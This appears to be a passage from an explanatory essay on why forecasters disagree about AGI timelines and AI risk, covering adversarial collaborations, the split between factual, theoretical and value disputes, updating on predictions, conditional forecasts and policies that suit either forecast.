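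Agreement on a central forecast didn't help much either. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the worried group an 88 percent chance, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. Some sceptics expected the remaining tasks to matter a great deal, or expected people to choose not to deploy such AI widely.

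The participants also disagreed about both the likelihood of the economic growth in question and what it would mean. The sceptics all put its probability at 11.2 percent or lower, while the worried participants put it at 15 percent or higher. Ten participants thought such growth would imply a higher risk of catastrophe, eight a lower risk, and four no difference. Some took it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was on its way.

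Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to general habits of thought. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and expected the world to change slowly. The worried group thought the past was a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. Their disagreement is much like one about how much weight a model deserves.

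Academics who take part in adversarial collaborations also often keep their original views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey in which about 34 percent of participants said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said that nobody had, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. Some of that last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, which is useful progress that a count of changed minds would miss.

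### Facts, theories and values

Specialists disagree in a similar way. Sarma et al. report that views on timelines and risk often differ widely, even among colleagues with similar training and the same evidence. Different definitions of AGI explain only some of this. They cite a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve one by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30 percent.

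Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to say whether they disagree about facts, theoretical models or values. The growth rate of effective compute is a question of fact. Whether effective compute determines the date of AGI is a question of theory. How much economic benefit to give up for more safety is a question of values. Splitting a model into parameters works well for factual disagreements, but it can make a theoretical disagreement look like a factual one, as when a critic who rejects the model has to enter 10⁶⁰ FLOP as the compute needed for AGI. It also leaves out values, and a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may still want different policies.

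Some questions remain hard to answer even after the dispute has been narrowed to them. Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence on whether scaling up current methods is enough for AGI to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. If the resulting models did well on novel tasks, the case for scaling would be much stronger, but nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a model has generalised or only recombined familiar examples. Questions about AI's economic effects can be just as hard, because users may misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster.

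### Predictions on which the two views differ

New parameter values can't change the weight people give the model, but the outcome of an event can if the event is much likelier on one view than on the other. Suppose the model in the earlier illustration gives an event an 80 percent chance and the rival view gives it 20 percent. If the event happens, everyone should multiply their odds in favour of the model by four. The person with a weight of 0.2 moves to 0.5, and their forecast for AGI rises from 22 to 40 percent. The other person's forecast rises from 64 to 68 percent. The gap shrinks from 42 points to 28, and after three such independent successes it is about 3 points.

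This works only if both views make definite predictions, which can be hard to arrange. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports an experiment from an adversarial collaboration between rival theories of consciousness, describes two problems. A theory that an experiment doesn't directly test may need extra assumptions to predict anything, so its supporters have little confidence in the prediction. Researchers looking for a test that involves every theory can also end up testing a side issue. Benson-Tilsen's view has the first problem, because it predicts little about what AI will do in the next year except that some kinds of creativity will be absent.

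A surprising success may also fail to test the point in dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute asked whether, by 2030, AI would supply the key pieces of a solution to one of several open problems, including the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems. Both groups considered this unlikely. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis appears to meet the condition more than three years early, though a panel of experts would have to confirm that the key pieces came from the AI. But both groups had said such a result would barely change their estimates of the risk. The proof hasn't settled the dispute over missing ideas either, because Benson-Tilsen had asked for new concepts.

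### Forecasts that depend on stated events

Forecasters can also say how their dates would change under various investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking for this because a government can't learn from a plain forecast, such as a 20 percent chance of some event, whether its own actions would change that chance.

Conditional questions suit a dispute about a model's structure, because people can answer them without using the model. For example, an interviewer could ask two forecasters for the chance of AGI within ten years if governments halved the growth of effective compute. If one thinks AGI is held up by a lack of computing power and the other by a lack of ideas, their answers would differ even if they had originally forecast the same date.

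The question has to specify why the event happens. Growth in computing power might halve because of new laws or because investors lost faith in AI. Investors' loss of faith would be evidence against early AGI on almost any view, so an answer based on it would reveal little about whether computing power sets the date. Rosenberg and colleagues met this ambiguity in their study. A new AI law might reduce risk, but its passage might also mean that AI had become more alarming. They think most participants answered with the second kind of inference in mind, so the answers don't show whether people thought the events themselves would help or do harm.

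People may also be poor judges of how they would react. The worried participants estimated existential risk if AI caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. Their median estimate was 37 percent when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17 percent when they spent an hour. The latter was lower than their estimate if the disasters didn't happen. They also mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet several lowered their forecasts during the study because of the political response to AI.

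### Plans that suit either forecast

People can sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on a forecast. Suppose AGI would cause 100 units of harm if it arrived before a government was ready, and preparations would reduce the harm to 40 but impose a burden of 10 units whether or not AGI arrived. The preparations are worthwhile if the chance of AGI is above about 17 percent, since they prevent 60 units of harm if it comes. The person who forecasts 64 percent and the person who forecasts 22 percent should both support them. If the burden were 20 units, only the first person should. Someone who gave the model no weight, and so forecast 10 percent, would reject the preparations even if the burden were 10 units.

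Governments already plan this way for other dangers. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without waiting to agree on its probability. For AGI, Sarma and colleagues recommend plans that let a government change its aims, respond to surprises and withstand shocks. They also suggest basing different decisions on different evidence. Safety measures should depend on what AI can do, for example, while help for workers can wait for signs that AI is displacing them. But they warn that if AGI is only a few years away, a government that waits for each piece of evidence may run out of time.

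Both sides can support some plans, such as measuring how much of AI research AI can do. This would give early warning of a speed-up in AI progress, whether it came from better use of computing power or from faster discovery of missing ideas. A strict limit on computing power is much harder to agree on, because its effect depends on what is holding AGI back. A government considering such a limit still has to decide how far to trust the compute-based model.
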